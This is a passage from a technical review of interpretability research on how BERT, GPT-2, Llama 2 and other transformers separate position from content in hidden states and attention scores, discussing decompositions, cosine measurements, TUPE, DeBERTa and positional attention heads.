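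The split also treats a text's topic as contributing equally at every position. This is doubtful in a model with a causal mask, because the hidden state at the second position depends on only two tokens, which can carry little information about the topic. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied how such a component develops in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small rotary transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of a biased die, using dice with different biases for different sequences. The model is not given the identity of the die and has to infer it from the rolls.

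After a long sequence of rolls, the hidden states contained a vector characteristic of the die, which Yan and colleagues call a task vector. Earlier in the sequence, the hidden states contained a weighted average of the vectors for all the training dice, and the weights closely followed the probability of each die given the rolls so far.

If two equally common dice have task vectors θ and −θ, each has a weight of 0.5 before the first roll, and their contributions cancel. Once the first die is 90% likely, the total contribution is 0.9θ − 0.1θ, or 0.8θ, and it approaches θ as the evidence accumulates. A context mean averages this contribution over all positions, so if the average is 0.9θ, the remainder at early positions must be near −0.9θ to correct it. A topic in GPT-2 or Llama 2 probably behaves similarly, so part of the topic information goes into the remainder too. BERT should have less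 of this problem because each token can attend to the entire text.

Song and Zhong's summary figures average over layers, which could hide differences between layers. Yan and colleagues, for example, found that task information in 12 pretrained language models is concentrated in a band of middle layers.

### The angle between position and context

The result most relevant to a clean split is the cosine similarity between the position means and the context means. Song and Zhong report values that differ considerably between models:

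| Model | How it receives position | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BERT | A learned vector added to the input | About 0.05 | 87° |
| BLOOM | A distance penalty on attention | About 0.15 | 81° |
| Llama 2 | Rotary encoding | 0.19 to 0.32 | 79° to 71° |

These are absolute values. Each set of means sums to zero, so the signed dot products between every position mean and every context mean would average to zero for any model.

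The paper describes the measure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. For random vectors with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's, the average absolute cosine is about 0.03, while the largest among 3.3 million independent pairs would be a little under 0.2. If 0.05 is the average, GPT-2's position and context means are slightly less perpendicular than random vectors would be. If it is the maximum, they are much closer to perpendicular than chance can explain, and the model must be keeping them that way.

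"Near-orthogonal" is a fair description of GPT-2 and BERT, but it is too strong for Llama 2 on either reading of the reported 0.19 to 0.32. Llama 2's vectors have at least 4,096 entries, so the average size of a random cosine is at most 0.0125, and the largest among the 3.3 million pairs would be about 0.08. The reported values are at least 15 times that average and more than twice that maximum.

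Removing a position direction also removes part of any context mean that overlaps with it. The share of the mean's squared length that is lost equals the square of the cosine between the two. That share is 0.25% at a cosine of 0.05, about 2% at 0.15, and about 10% at 0.32. Removing several position directions could take away more.

GPT-2 and BERT may separate position and context better because they receive position as a separate vector, whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 must form any position component through attention, which also depends on the words. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the position method, because it involves only four models, which also differ in size, training data and age.

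A few very large entries could also inflate the cosine in the newer models. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but they are at right angles without their first entry. *Everyone Was Right* addresses this by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before splitting the hidden states. Repeating the measurement on Llama 2 with this correction would show whether the overlap is spread across the vector or comes from a few entries.

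### Why smooth position means need few dimensions

Song and Zhong prove a theorem that connects the smoothness of the position means with their small number of dimensions. If the dot products between every pair of position means change gradually from one position to the next, and the changes themselves also vary gradually, then a few slow cosine waves can reproduce the table of dot products with a small error. The error shrinks as we use more waves, and it shrinks faster for smoother tables. Since the dot products determine the shape of the curve that the position means trace, the means must lie close to a space with only as many dimensions as there are waves.

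For example, if a number rises steadily over 512 positions, a single cosine that completes half a cycle over the same stretch accounts for 98.6% of its variance, and adding the next useful wave brings the total to 99.8%. If the same 512 numbers are shuffled at random, the first cosine accounts for only about 0.2% on average, because the sequence is no longer smooth enough to describe with a few slow waves.

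The theorem does not explain why training produces smooth position means. The means could also occupy a small number of dimensions without being smooth. For example, if they alternated between two opposite vectors at odd and even positions, they would lie on a single line but jump at every step.

Song and Zhong gave the models random tokens to test whether the smoothness comes from the texts rather than the model. The texts could produce it if, for instance, the samples tended to begin in a similar way, because particular kinds of words would then occur at particular positions and affect the averages. The pattern persisted with random tokens, so the position means do not depend on grammar or topic. This is not very surprising for GPT-2 and BERT, since their inputs contain position vectors whatever the tokens are.

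The result is more informative for models without position vectors, and a later experiment on a newer model is consistent with it. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much a token's absolute position explains the variation in query-key scores after accounting for the distance between tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B (2024), absolute position explained an average of 1.2% of the variation on natural text and between 1.1% and 1.3% on random tokens. The effect is small, but it does not seem to depend on the content of the text.

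Song and Zhong argue that smooth position means suit language because, in most sentences, a word's exact position matters less than its rough distance from other words. If adding an adverb shifts the rest of a sentence by one place, the other words keep nearly the same roles, and a model with smooth position means will treat them almost as before.

Arithmetic requires a model to treat neighbouring positions very differently. To find the tens digit of 483 + 256, it has to combine the 8 with the 5, and the digits next to them matter only for the carry. When Song and Zhong trained transformers on addition, the smooth pattern broke down. This is good evidence that models learn smoothness from their task rather than having it imposed by the architecture. The tidy geometry in language models may therefore not extend to everything they do, since they sometimes have to add numbers or copy a code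 character by character.

### Where the words are

The four-part split has no term for the word itself. A position mean averages over the words that occur at that position, and a context mean averages over all the words in a text. Information about which word is present therefore ends up mostly in the remainder, as it did for "dog" and "man" in the example.

If the 512 words of each text at GPT-2's input were independent draws from one vocabulary, the context means would capture 1/512, or 0.2%, of the variation in the word vectors, and nearly all the rest would go into the remainder. Real texts repeat words and stick to topics, so the context means capture more than that, but each text still contains many different words. Song and Zhong call the remainder non-negligible.

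The remainder combines the effect of the word itself with any real interaction between meaning and position, so a large remainder is not evidence that the two are entangled. The design cannot separate these effects because a text has only one token at each position, which leaves no repeated measurements to compare. A researcher could get around this by running the same passage after introductions of different lengths, so that the same words occur at different positions, but the introductions would also change what those words can attend to.

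*Everyone Was Right* suggests how large the missing word term could be. It splits hidden states by word and word class, such as noun or verb, and reports true shares of variance. The individual word accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation, word class for 1% to 3%, and the interaction between the two for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% is specific to the context in which the word appears. "Context" is much broader here than in Song and Zhong's split. It includes the topic, the neighbouring words and the position, so these figures do not show how much of the variation is due to position alone.

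Averages by word also appear to change systematically across layers in current models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* averages each vocabulary token's hidden states over all its occurrences. It predicts how these averages change from layer to layer using only the model's static embeddings, its frozen weights and the average attention between each pair of tokens. With no fitted parameters, the predictions followed the real averages in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

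But the averages describe a model less well as it learns. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every attention head with its average behaviour left the loss unchanged. Later, as the models began to use the particular text they were given, the same replacement raised the loss. Splitting hidden states by word also leaves position in the remainder, where Song and Zhong's split leaves word identity.

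In Yan and colleagues' small models, a hidden state late in a sequence is approximately the sum of a position mean, a task vector and a vector for the current token. The remainder tends to zero as the sequence gets longer. This is close to a clean sum of meaning and position, and it shows that a rotary transformer can learn one.

The result depends on the kind of sequence, though. In most of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the task and the current token are enough to determine the probabilities of the next token, so the model doesn't need to store anything else. In another experiment, they scattered the characters of a balanced string of brackets among random digits. This requires the model to track which brackets are still open, however long ago they appeared, and the additive description failed. Natural language has many dependencies of this kind, such as quotation marks or a subject separated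 from its verb by a long clause, so the remainder in a large language model probably contains more than the current word.

Adding a word term to Song and Zhong's split would take more than one extra average. Their grid is balanced because each text has exactly one hidden state at each position, but words are spread unevenly across texts. If "plaintiff" occurs mainly in legal texts, its average hidden state will include part of the legal topic, and subtracting both the word's average and the text's average will remove some of that topic twice. A regression that estimates the terms together can reduce this problem, but when a word occurs in only one text, no method can separate the word's contribution from the text's.

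### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full four-part split, including the angle between position and context means, on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest partial replication is by Dong and colleagues, who calculated position means the same way and also removed them from running models to test their effect. Their main experiments used versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that they trained further on the same data with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no position encoding.

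Such a set of models could show whether the position method is responsible for the larger overlap in BLOOM and Llama 2. Dong and colleagues did not separate the context mean from the remainder, however. Their "semantic vector" is everything left after subtracting the position part, so it combines the topic, the word and any interaction with position. Their results support the finding that position means have a regular structure in rotary models, but do not show how close those means are to being perpendicular to the topic component.

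## Splitting attention scores into word and position terms in BERT and GPT-2

Averages of hidden states can show that a model stores position apart from meaning, but not that it uses the two separately. Attention scores are a better place to look for separate use, because when each input is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, the query-key score splits exactly into word and position terms.

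### The four terms

Suppose the input for token i is wᵢ + pᵢ, a word vector plus a position vector. A head's query and key matrices, multiplied together, form a single matrix W, and the score between tokens i and j expands to

(wᵢ + pᵢ) W (wⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = wᵢWwⱼᵀ + wᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWwⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ

The word-word term depends only on the two words being compared, and the position-position term only on their positions. The other two are cross terms. The word-position term lets the current word raise the scores of certain positions, and the position-word term lets the current position raise the scores of certain words. If both cross terms are negligible, the head's scores are approximately the sum of a word part and a position part. Some theoretical work assumes this separation from the start. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* is one example.

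For example, suppose each embedding has two entries, the first for the word and the second for the position. The current token has word vector (1, 0) and position vector (0, 1), and the other token has word vector (2, 0) and position vector (0, 3). The matrix W has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2).

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Word-word | 1 × 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Word-position | 1 × 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 |
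| Position-word | 1 × 0 × 2 | 0 |
| Position-position | 1 × 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Score | | 9.5 |

The word and position embeddings are perpendicular here, but the word-position term is still 1.5 because W links the two axes. Perpendicular embeddings therefore remove the cross terms only if the head's weights also keep word and position apart.

The size of each term also depends on how we divide the input into word and position vectors. If we add one fixed vector to every word vector and subtract it from every position vector, their sums stay the same but the terms change. This matters in GPT-2, where the average word vector is far from zero. The product of that average with pⱼ is the same for every current word, so it is a preference for certain positions, but it falls in the word-position term. Subtracting the averages before expanding the score avoids this.

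### BERT without cross terms

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) plots the four terms in BERT's first layer for a batch of sentences. Both cross terms looked uniform across positions. Adding a constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so a truly uniform term would have no effect on attention.

The plot is weak evidence by itself, since Ke and colleagues give no numbers for it. A plot averaged over many sentences could also look uniform even if individual words were strongly associated with particular positions. If "however" were associated with early positions and "it" with late ones, the two patterns would cancel in the average.

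Ke and colleagues had other reasons to drop the cross terms. A word's absolute position has little to do with which word it is, particularly in BERT, whose training examples join sentences in a way that lets a word appear almost anywhere. They also objected to using the same query and key matrices for words and positions, which are very different kinds of information.

Their alternative, TUPE, adds no position vector to the input. Each head computes one score from the hidden states and another from the position vectors, using separate matrices, and adds the two. BERT's input starts with a special token whose final hidden state represents the whole text in classification tasks. Heads that favour nearby tokens could make this token attend mostly to the first few words, so TUPE replaces the token's position scores with learned constants.

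To separate the effects of these changes, Ke and colleagues trained intermediate versions and tested them on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks:

| Model | Matrices for word and position | Cross terms | Start token | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Shared | Kept | Ordinary | 82.96 |
| BERT variant | Separate | Kept | Ordinary | 83.64 |
| TUPE variant | Separate | Removed | Ordinary | 83.81 |
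| TUPE | Separate | Removed | Special | 84.47 |

Removing the cross terms accounts for only 0.17 of the total gain of 1.51 points, while separate matrices account for 0.68 and the special start token for 0.66. Scores on some individual tasks changed more than the average, in both directions. Without cross terms, the score on a sentence-similarity task rose from 87.47 to 88.97, while accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 71.31% to 69.54%.

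A model of this type can therefore do about as well without cross terms. This leaves open whether BERT uses its cross terms, because Ke and colleagues trained new models, which could have learned to get the same effect in another way.

### DeBERTa's relative positions

He, Liu and colleagues (2020) kept the cross terms in *DeBERTa* and found that they help. DeBERTa represents each token's content and position with separate vectors, and its position vectors represent the distance between two tokens, up to a limit of 512. Each of the two cross terms combines this distance with the content of a different token in the pair. He and colleagues dropped the position-position term, arguing that it adds little when positions are relative.

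They then trained two versions, each without one of the cross terms. Accuracy on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, fell from 71.7% to 69.3% in one version and 69.6% in the other. Scores on the three other benchmarks fell by less. On MNLI, a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another, the loss was 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Ke and colleagues see no contradiction with their own result, because it concerns absolute positions. The algebra supports them. BERT's word-position term depends on the current word and the other token's absolute position, but not on the current word's position. It can raise a word's attention to position 37, but not to whichever position comes next. DeBERTa's cross terms can do the latter, which is much more useful for a word like "the", whose noun usually follows within a few words.

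The two experiments also removed different things. TUPE kept a position-position term when it dropped the cross terms, whereas DeBERTa's attention gets position information only from its cross terms, so deleting one removes some information about distance as well as its interaction with content. A better test of the interaction would replace both cross terms with a single learned number for each distance, as in T5.

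The more recent DeepSeek V2 and V3 models (2024) also give content its own term in the attention score. Each query and key has one part without position encoding and another with rotary encoding, and the score adds the results from the two. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind. They used linear probes on the compressed vector that supplies the content part of the key to predict which of 16 stretches of the text a token came from.

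The probes were right 13–22% of the time, two to three and a half times the 6.25% expected by chance. S and colleagues nevertheless describe this as near chance and call the vector a pure content representation. Some leakage is unsurprising, because the model computes the content part from hidden states that earlier attention layers have changed.

### GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 has no separate channels for word and position, so any separation in its attention scores must come from training. Kamoda and colleagues expanded the scores in its first layer and included layer normalisation, which divides every term by the scales of the two tokens. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector, or bias, to each query, which produces two more terms, bias-word and bias-position. These give higher scores to certain words or positions whatever the current token is.

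Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six terms in turn, recomputed the softmax, and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the two heads they plotted, the cross terms had less effect than the other four.

One head's word-word term helps to join the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split. When the current token is "iens", "sap" gets the highest score in the whole vocabulary, completing "sapiens". The bias-position term rises steadily along the text, while the position-position term goes up and down in waves, and their sum favours nearby tokens. GPT-2's position table has the same linear and wave-like patterns. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, report that masked language models learn similar waves, which concentrate attention on nearby tokens.

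In the other head, the position terms alone do not predict where attention goes. Its word-word scores range from about −50 to 100 and are highest for another copy of the current token. Its position-position scores mostly stay between −40 and 0. A head can therefore have a clear positional preference that the word scores usually outweigh.

### Neighbours and copied tokens in deeper layers

Song and Zhong applied the same expansion to deeper layers, using the position mean as the position part. Their non-positional part is the context mean plus the interaction remainder, so it includes the individual word as well as the topic.

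Song and Zhong used this split to study induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". They examined three attention patterns linked to this ability. The position-position term determined the pattern in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the non-positional term determined it in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. They conclude that induction heads work by matching tokens rather than by memorising distances.

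The matching still depends on position at an earlier step. In the mechanism Elhage and colleagues described, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it. "Lovelace" then carries a record that "Ada" came before it, which lets the second "Ada" attend to "Lovelace". This record belongs to the non-positional part because it differs from text to text, even though creating it required position.

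Song and Zhong also measured how often heads prefer nearby tokens based on position. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, or at least 62 of 144, the position-position term was highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. These heads were most common in the early layers. For this test, they added the overall average back to the position means because doing so made the pattern stronger. The causal mask also makes the condition easier to meet, since any term that rises steadily with position is highest at the current token, the last one the head can see. The result is good evidence that a preference for recent tokens is widespread, but it does not show that position outweighs the words in those heads.

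### Separation in the weights

If heads treat the two parts separately, their weights should show it. Song and Zhong propose that in most heads

W ≈ VLVᵀ + D + noise

Here the columns of V are the main directions of the position means, L is a small matrix that acts within those directions, and D is diagonal. This decomposition was tested in a middle layer of GPT-2 by setting aside the diagonal of W, rotating the rest so that its first axes matched the main position directions, and discarding the small entries. In many heads, the remaining large entries were concentrated in the first 20 or so axes, so a substantial part of these heads' weights acts on position.

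The diagonal part, D, is supposed to account for the words. In the ideal case that Song and Zhong describe, D multiplies every entry by the same number, and each hidden state is a position part t plus a perpendicular part c. Both cross terms between t and c are then zero, because c contributes nothing through VLVᵀ and D only rescales the dot product of t with c, which is zero.

GPT-2 cannot match this ideal exactly. Each head's queries and keys have 64 entries, so W has rank at most 64, while multiplying every entry of an embedding by the same number preserves all 768 dimensions. The "noise" must therefore cancel D in most directions. A visible diagonal can arise more simply if a head compares tokens within a random 64-dimensional subspace. The diagonal entries of its matrix are then about eight times the typical size of the others. Such a head has small cross terms only if its 64 dimensions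 do not mix position with the rest.

Because the softmax exponentiates the score, the sum of four terms always becomes a product of four factors. The factors all share the same W, so changing it to adjust one will generally alter the others. Song and Zhong also prove that each factor behaves as if it had its own matrix if the two parts are near-orthogonal and W is the sum of four matrices, each built from a few of the vectors that make up the parts.

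This works because a matrix built from position vectors acts on its input by taking dot products with those vectors. If the dot products are close to zero for words, words barely affect the output. The error grows with the overlap between the word and position parts and with the strength of the weights. For example, if a position component has strength 1, an overlap of 0.05 can change an attention weight before rescaling by about 5%, and an overlap of 0.3 can change it by about 35%. If the strength is 10, an overlap of 0.05 can change it by about 65%.

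The theorem keeps both cross factors. It shows that a model could adjust them independently, but it does not show that they are small. It also assumes weights of a suitable form without proving that training produces such weights.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports that some heads learned during training to attend only to certain positions, whatever the input. It points out that when a model adds position to the hidden state, such a head has to read from a position subspace separate from the rest of that state.

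### Competition in the softmax

Even with no cross terms, word and position interact when the softmax turns scores into weights. Suppose there are only two tokens, a nearby one with a position score of 2 and a word score of 0, and a distant one with a position score of 0 and a word score of 3. The softmax exponentiates each total score, giving e², or 7.4, and e³, or 20.1, then divides by their sum, so the distant token gets 73% of the attention. If the nearby token's position score rises to 4, its exponential becomes 54.6 and the distant token's share drops to 27%, even though the distant token's word score hasn't changed.

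Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximated GPT-2's first layer with this product form, in which each attention weight is a positional factor times a content factor, divided by the total for all tokens. The positional factor depended only weakly on the current word, which suggests that the word-position term is small in this layer. In six heads, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong tokens. Gibson chose these heads because they spread their attention widely and depend little on content, so they are among the easiest to separate.

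The same caution applies to the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues plotted and the examples that Song and Zhong selected. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a few with large cross terms could matter for particular tasks. A head's behaviour can also change with the text. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) calls a head positional on a given input if shuffling the keys leaves its scores unchanged, and symbolic if the scores move with the keys. The paper studies a type of rotary head, and any head of this type counts as positional when all the earlier keys are identical. A stronger test would delete the cross terms from every head of a trained GPT-2 and measure the change in perplexity on many kinds of text.

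Newer methods divide the score into finer parts than word and position terms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by the interactions between individual features of the two tokens. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small subspaces in which interpretable features of queries and keys align. Either method could reveal an interaction too specific to show up in the average size of a cross term.

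*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) intervenes directly on the attention scores of a head that helps a model match closing brackets to opening ones. Rotary encoding applies to 64 of the 256 entries in the head's queries and keys, so the score has a rotated part and an unrotated part. The head's strongest attention fell on the matching bracket in 17.57% of cases with both parts, 15.27% with only the unrotated part, and 0.041% with only the rotated part.

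The researchers then replaced the key at the matching bracket with one from the same position in another sequence, where the bracket was a different type. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, so content accounts for most of this head's attention to the matching bracket. The rotated part is almost useless alone but adds 2.3 percentage points when combined with the unrotated part, so testing each part separately would understate what position contributes.

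## What each layer adds to the position signal in BERT and GPT-2

A hidden state is a running sum, so we can trace each part of it back to the component that produced it and look for the sources of the position signal. Attention scores don't show what the model then adds to the hidden state.

### BERT's vectors as a sum of four terms

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write each of BERT's hidden states as

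e = i + h + f + c

Here i comes from the input, h from all the attention layers so far, f from all the feed-forward networks, and c from the model's fixed biases. BERT's input is the sum of the static embedding, the position embedding and a segment vector, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second passage.

BERT normalises the running sum after every addition, so the derivation has to carry each term through layer normalisation. Let x be the vector that enters a layer, a the attention output without its biases, and bₐ those biases. Write m₁ and s₁ for the average and standard deviation of the sum's entries, and β₁ for the learned shift. If T₁ stands for multiplying each entry by its learned scale, or gain, and dividing by s₁, the result is

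y = T₁(x + a + bₐ − m₁) + β₁

The feed-forward network takes y and produces an output f with a bias b_f. After the second normalisation, the vector is

z = T₂(y + f + b_f − m₂) + β₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

z = T₂T₁x + T₂T₁a + T₂f + c

where c collects everything else: T₂T₁(bₐ − m₁) + T₂(β₁ + b_f − m₂) + β₂. The next layer rescales these four terms and adds its own contributions to the last three. Mickus and colleagues checked that the terms add up to BERT's actual vectors to within 10⁻⁷ in each entry.

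Layer normalisation is not linear, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. The derivation avoids this problem by running the model first and then treating each divisor as a known number. The sum is therefore exact for that run, but it does not predict what would happen if the input changed. Moving a word to another position, for example, would change the divisors and so every term in the sum.

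The rescaling also shrinks earlier contributions more than later ones. If the gains were all 1 and each of the 24 normalisations in BERT's twelve layers divided by 1.2, the input would shrink by a factor of about 80, and the last feed-forward output by a factor of only 1.2.

### What each term contributes

Mickus and colleagues measure a term's share by taking its dot product with the full vector and dividing by the full vector's squared length, so the four shares add up to 1. Their data was about 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings. The input dominates at first, but its share falls to 4.5% in the last layer. Attention's average share is at most 30% in every layer, and the feed-forward share is at least 40% in most of them. The biases make up as much as 23% of the final vector.

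A term with a small share can still contain a lot of information. If the full vector is (4, 0) and two terms are (3, 2) and (1, −2), their shares are 75% and 25%, and the measure ignores the second entries because they cancel. Similarly, one term could contain a large position signal that another term mostly cancels.

For a more direct test, Mickus and colleagues trained classifiers on one term at a time for three tasks: recovering a masked word, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, and finding named entities such as people and companies. The table gives averages over five training runs. The first two columns are accuracies, and the third is an F1 score, which combines the share of entities found with the share of predicted entities that were correct.

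| Term | Masked words | Word senses | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.1% | 58.1% | 13.3 |
| Attention | 49.3% | 66.7% | 32.9 |
| Feed-forward | 53.8% | 64.6% | 30.8 |
| Biases | 9.7% | 57.3% | 5.1 |
| All four | 55.7% | 66.0% | 32.3 |

The feed-forward term is the best single term for predicting masked words, and the attention term is the best for identifying word senses. The input and bias terms are almost useless for word senses, since always choosing a word's most common sense would score 57%. On named entities, the difference between the attention term and the full vector is smaller than the variation between runs.

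The input term's 15.1% accuracy on masked words is also close to what a simple strategy would achieve. BERT's procedure replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask and leaves 10% unchanged. Copying the unchanged tokens and guessing "the" for every mask would give 14.8%, since "the" is the most common answer, at 6%.

The terms do not work independently. When Mickus and colleagues used BERT's own output layer instead of a new classifier, the feed-forward term alone scored 1.4%, but adding the bias term raised this to 48.8%. The feed-forward term already contained the information, but BERT's output layer could use it only with the right offset.

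### Why the terms do not separate meaning from position

This decomposition splits a vector into parts by source, and each part can carry both meaning and position. The input term contains the word and position vectors by construction. The attention term is a weighted sum of value vectors from other tokens. Those vectors carry information about the other tokens' words and positions, and the weights can also depend on position.

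Feed-forward networks also respond to position. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined Meta's OPT models and found neurons that were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. It identified position neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether a neuron is active. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found similar neurons in GPT-2 models, concentrated in the first three layers.

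Even the bias term carries some information about the text. The biases are fixed, but the averages and divisors that layer normalisation applies to them differ from token to token. This is presumably why a classifier trained on the bias term recovered 9.7% of the masked words, when always guessing "the" would recover 6%.

We could split some of the terms further. The rescaling acts on each part of the input separately, so the input term is exactly the sum of a scaled word vector, a scaled position vector and a scaled segment vector. The first layer's attention output splits the same way if we hold the attention weights fixed.

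The feed-forward network prevents this from continuing through the model, because its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for each part. Mickus and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each of BERT's feed-forward networks, which left 30–60% of the variance unexplained. Since the feed-forward term is also the largest in most layers, we cannot use the exact sum to determine how much of BERT's final vector is position.

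### How much the sums vary between training runs

An exact sum can still tell us little about transformers in general. Mickus and Vázquez (2023) tested this on machine translation models in *Why bother with geometry?*. They used two decompositions, one that split the sum by component and one that traced each part back to the source text, the translation so far or the biases. They trained three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random seed, and three that translated from larger groups of languages.

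For each term, they measured its length relative to the full vector and its cosine similarity to that vector. They then compared changes in these measures during training with changes in BLEU, a score for how closely translations match a reference. The correlations were often high, so the geometry reflects how well a model translates. But the correlations varied widely between the three Russian models. For the cosine of the bias term, the correlation was 0.095 in one run and 0.413 in another.

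For individual sentences, the measurements' correlations with translation quality were often much lower. The measurements barely depended on whether the model received the reference translation or searched for its own. Across training, the averages from the two procedures had rank correlations above 0.98.

If geometry reflected the task and the data, the three Russian models should have resembled each other more than they resembled the others. Permutation tests, which compare the observed similarity with the similarity after randomly relabelling the comparisons, confirmed this in only half the cases. No test on the second decomposition confirmed it.

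These results do not affect the algebra, but they are a reason to treat the shares measured in BERT as facts about one trained model. Mickus and colleagues also found much smaller input and bias shares in two versions of BERT fine-tuned for other tasks. But Mickus and Vázquez studied translation decoders and did not test position. Some position geometry recurs across runs, such as the helix that Yedidia found in eight of nine GPT-2 models.

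### Position after GPT-2's first feed-forward network

GPT-2 normalises only a copy of the running sum, so the input's position vector stays in the sum at full size instead of being shrunk by repeated rescaling, as it is in BERT. The feed-forward network still poses the same difficulty, but in the first layer we can measure how much it matters.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, do this by comparing two vectors. If e is a word vector, p a position vector and F the first feed-forward network, the position signal added to a real token is the result with p minus the result without it:

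[e + p + F(e + p)] − [e + F(e)] = p + F(e + p) − F(e)

The other vector is p + F(p), which uses only the position vector. If F were linear, the two vectors would be equal, and position would have the same effect on every word.

The researchers tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees, so position has a similar but not identical effect on different words.

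Part of this agreement is automatic, because both vectors contain p. The cosine would still be 0.8 if the feed-forward parts of the two vectors were each half as long as p and perpendicular to p and to each other. In that case, the network's response to position in a real token would have nothing in common with its response to position alone. Comparing the feed-forward parts without p would be a stricter test.

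The cosine of 0.99 at the first position mainly shows that three of the 768 entries agree. In p + F(p) at that position, these three entries are more than 15 standard deviations from the average and make up most of the vector's squared length.

This comparison also leaves out the first layer's attention and normalisation. When Ran-Milo and colleagues included them, the median cosine fell to 0.76, with 80% of values between 0.67 and 0.80. They could make this comparison only at the first position, where the token attends only to itself. At later positions, attention brings in other tokens, so it is unclear what counts as the position signal.

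Interventions give better evidence that the model uses the transformed signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured GPT-2's attention sink as the attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, averaged over the heads in most of the later layers.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
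| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap along the original position vectors | 0.557 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |

The sink therefore depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on which token it is. It arises because the three very large entries line up with the query biases, which makes the biases favour the first position. Zeroing the key weights for those entries reduced the attention to 0.367, while doing the same for three random entries had no effect.

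Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude from the two swaps that later layers rely on the transformed signal rather than the original position vector. The second swap supports this only weakly, because it exchanged only the part of the feed-forward output that lies along the original vectors. If that part was small, the swap changed very little. Both swaps also left the original vectors in the running sum.

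The sink also requires the model only to distinguish the first token from all the others, so it does not show that later layers use a transformed signal to tell position 20 from position 21.

### Heads that add a second position code

Attention heads in the next two layers do produce a graded signal. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella look for heads whose output differs most from what the average attention between vocabulary tokens would predict. Five of the top seven are positional, four in GPT-2's second layer and one in its third.

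Each head's output for a given token varies around its average across all occurrences of that token. A smooth function of position explained 90–99% of this variance, and a linear function of the rows of GPT-2's position table explained 61–67%.

Three of these heads attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The marker's value vector is the same wherever the current token is, so it cannot contain the current token's position. But the amount of attention the marker receives changes with that position. Let v be the marker's value vector after the head's output weights are applied. If a head gives the marker 90% of its attention at position 10 and 60% at position 150, it adds 0.9v at position 10 and 0.6v at position 150. The size of this contribution indicates how far into the text the token is.

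The current token's position vector almost completely controls this attention. A linear regression on that vector predicted the attention to the marker with an R² of 0.996, 0.935 and 0.911 in the three heads. The mechanism resembles the one Haviv and colleagues conjectured for models without position vectors, in which the first token's share of attention falls as the number of tokens grows. But this model already has a position vector and converts it into another form.

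Attention to the marker explains only 23–41% of the variation in these heads' outputs. The rest of the position signal comes from attention to nearby tokens, which also shifts with position. Of the other two heads in the group, one attends mostly to the preceding token and the other spreads its attention widely, so neither focuses on the marker.

These heads put most of their position signal in directions that the original position code barely uses, so they are not simply strengthening that code. Adler and colleagues found the ten directions that account for 99.8% of the variance in the position vectors from position 8 to position 191. Only 0.2%, 2.3%, 5.0%, 7.1% and 18.8% of the variance in the heads' position signals lay within those directions, although the signals were about as large as the original vectors or larger.

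"New directions" is therefore a fair description but not strictly accurate. Ten random directions in a 768-dimensional space would hold 1.3% of the variance on average. Four of the five heads exceed this, one by a factor of 14, so training did not generally push the new code away from the old one.

The new position code has a similar shape to the old one. Each head's position signal traces a smooth, almost entirely two-dimensional curve, with one coordinate rising or falling steadily and the other following an arc. The heads share some directions. The average overlap between two heads' subspaces ranged from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.004 by chance.

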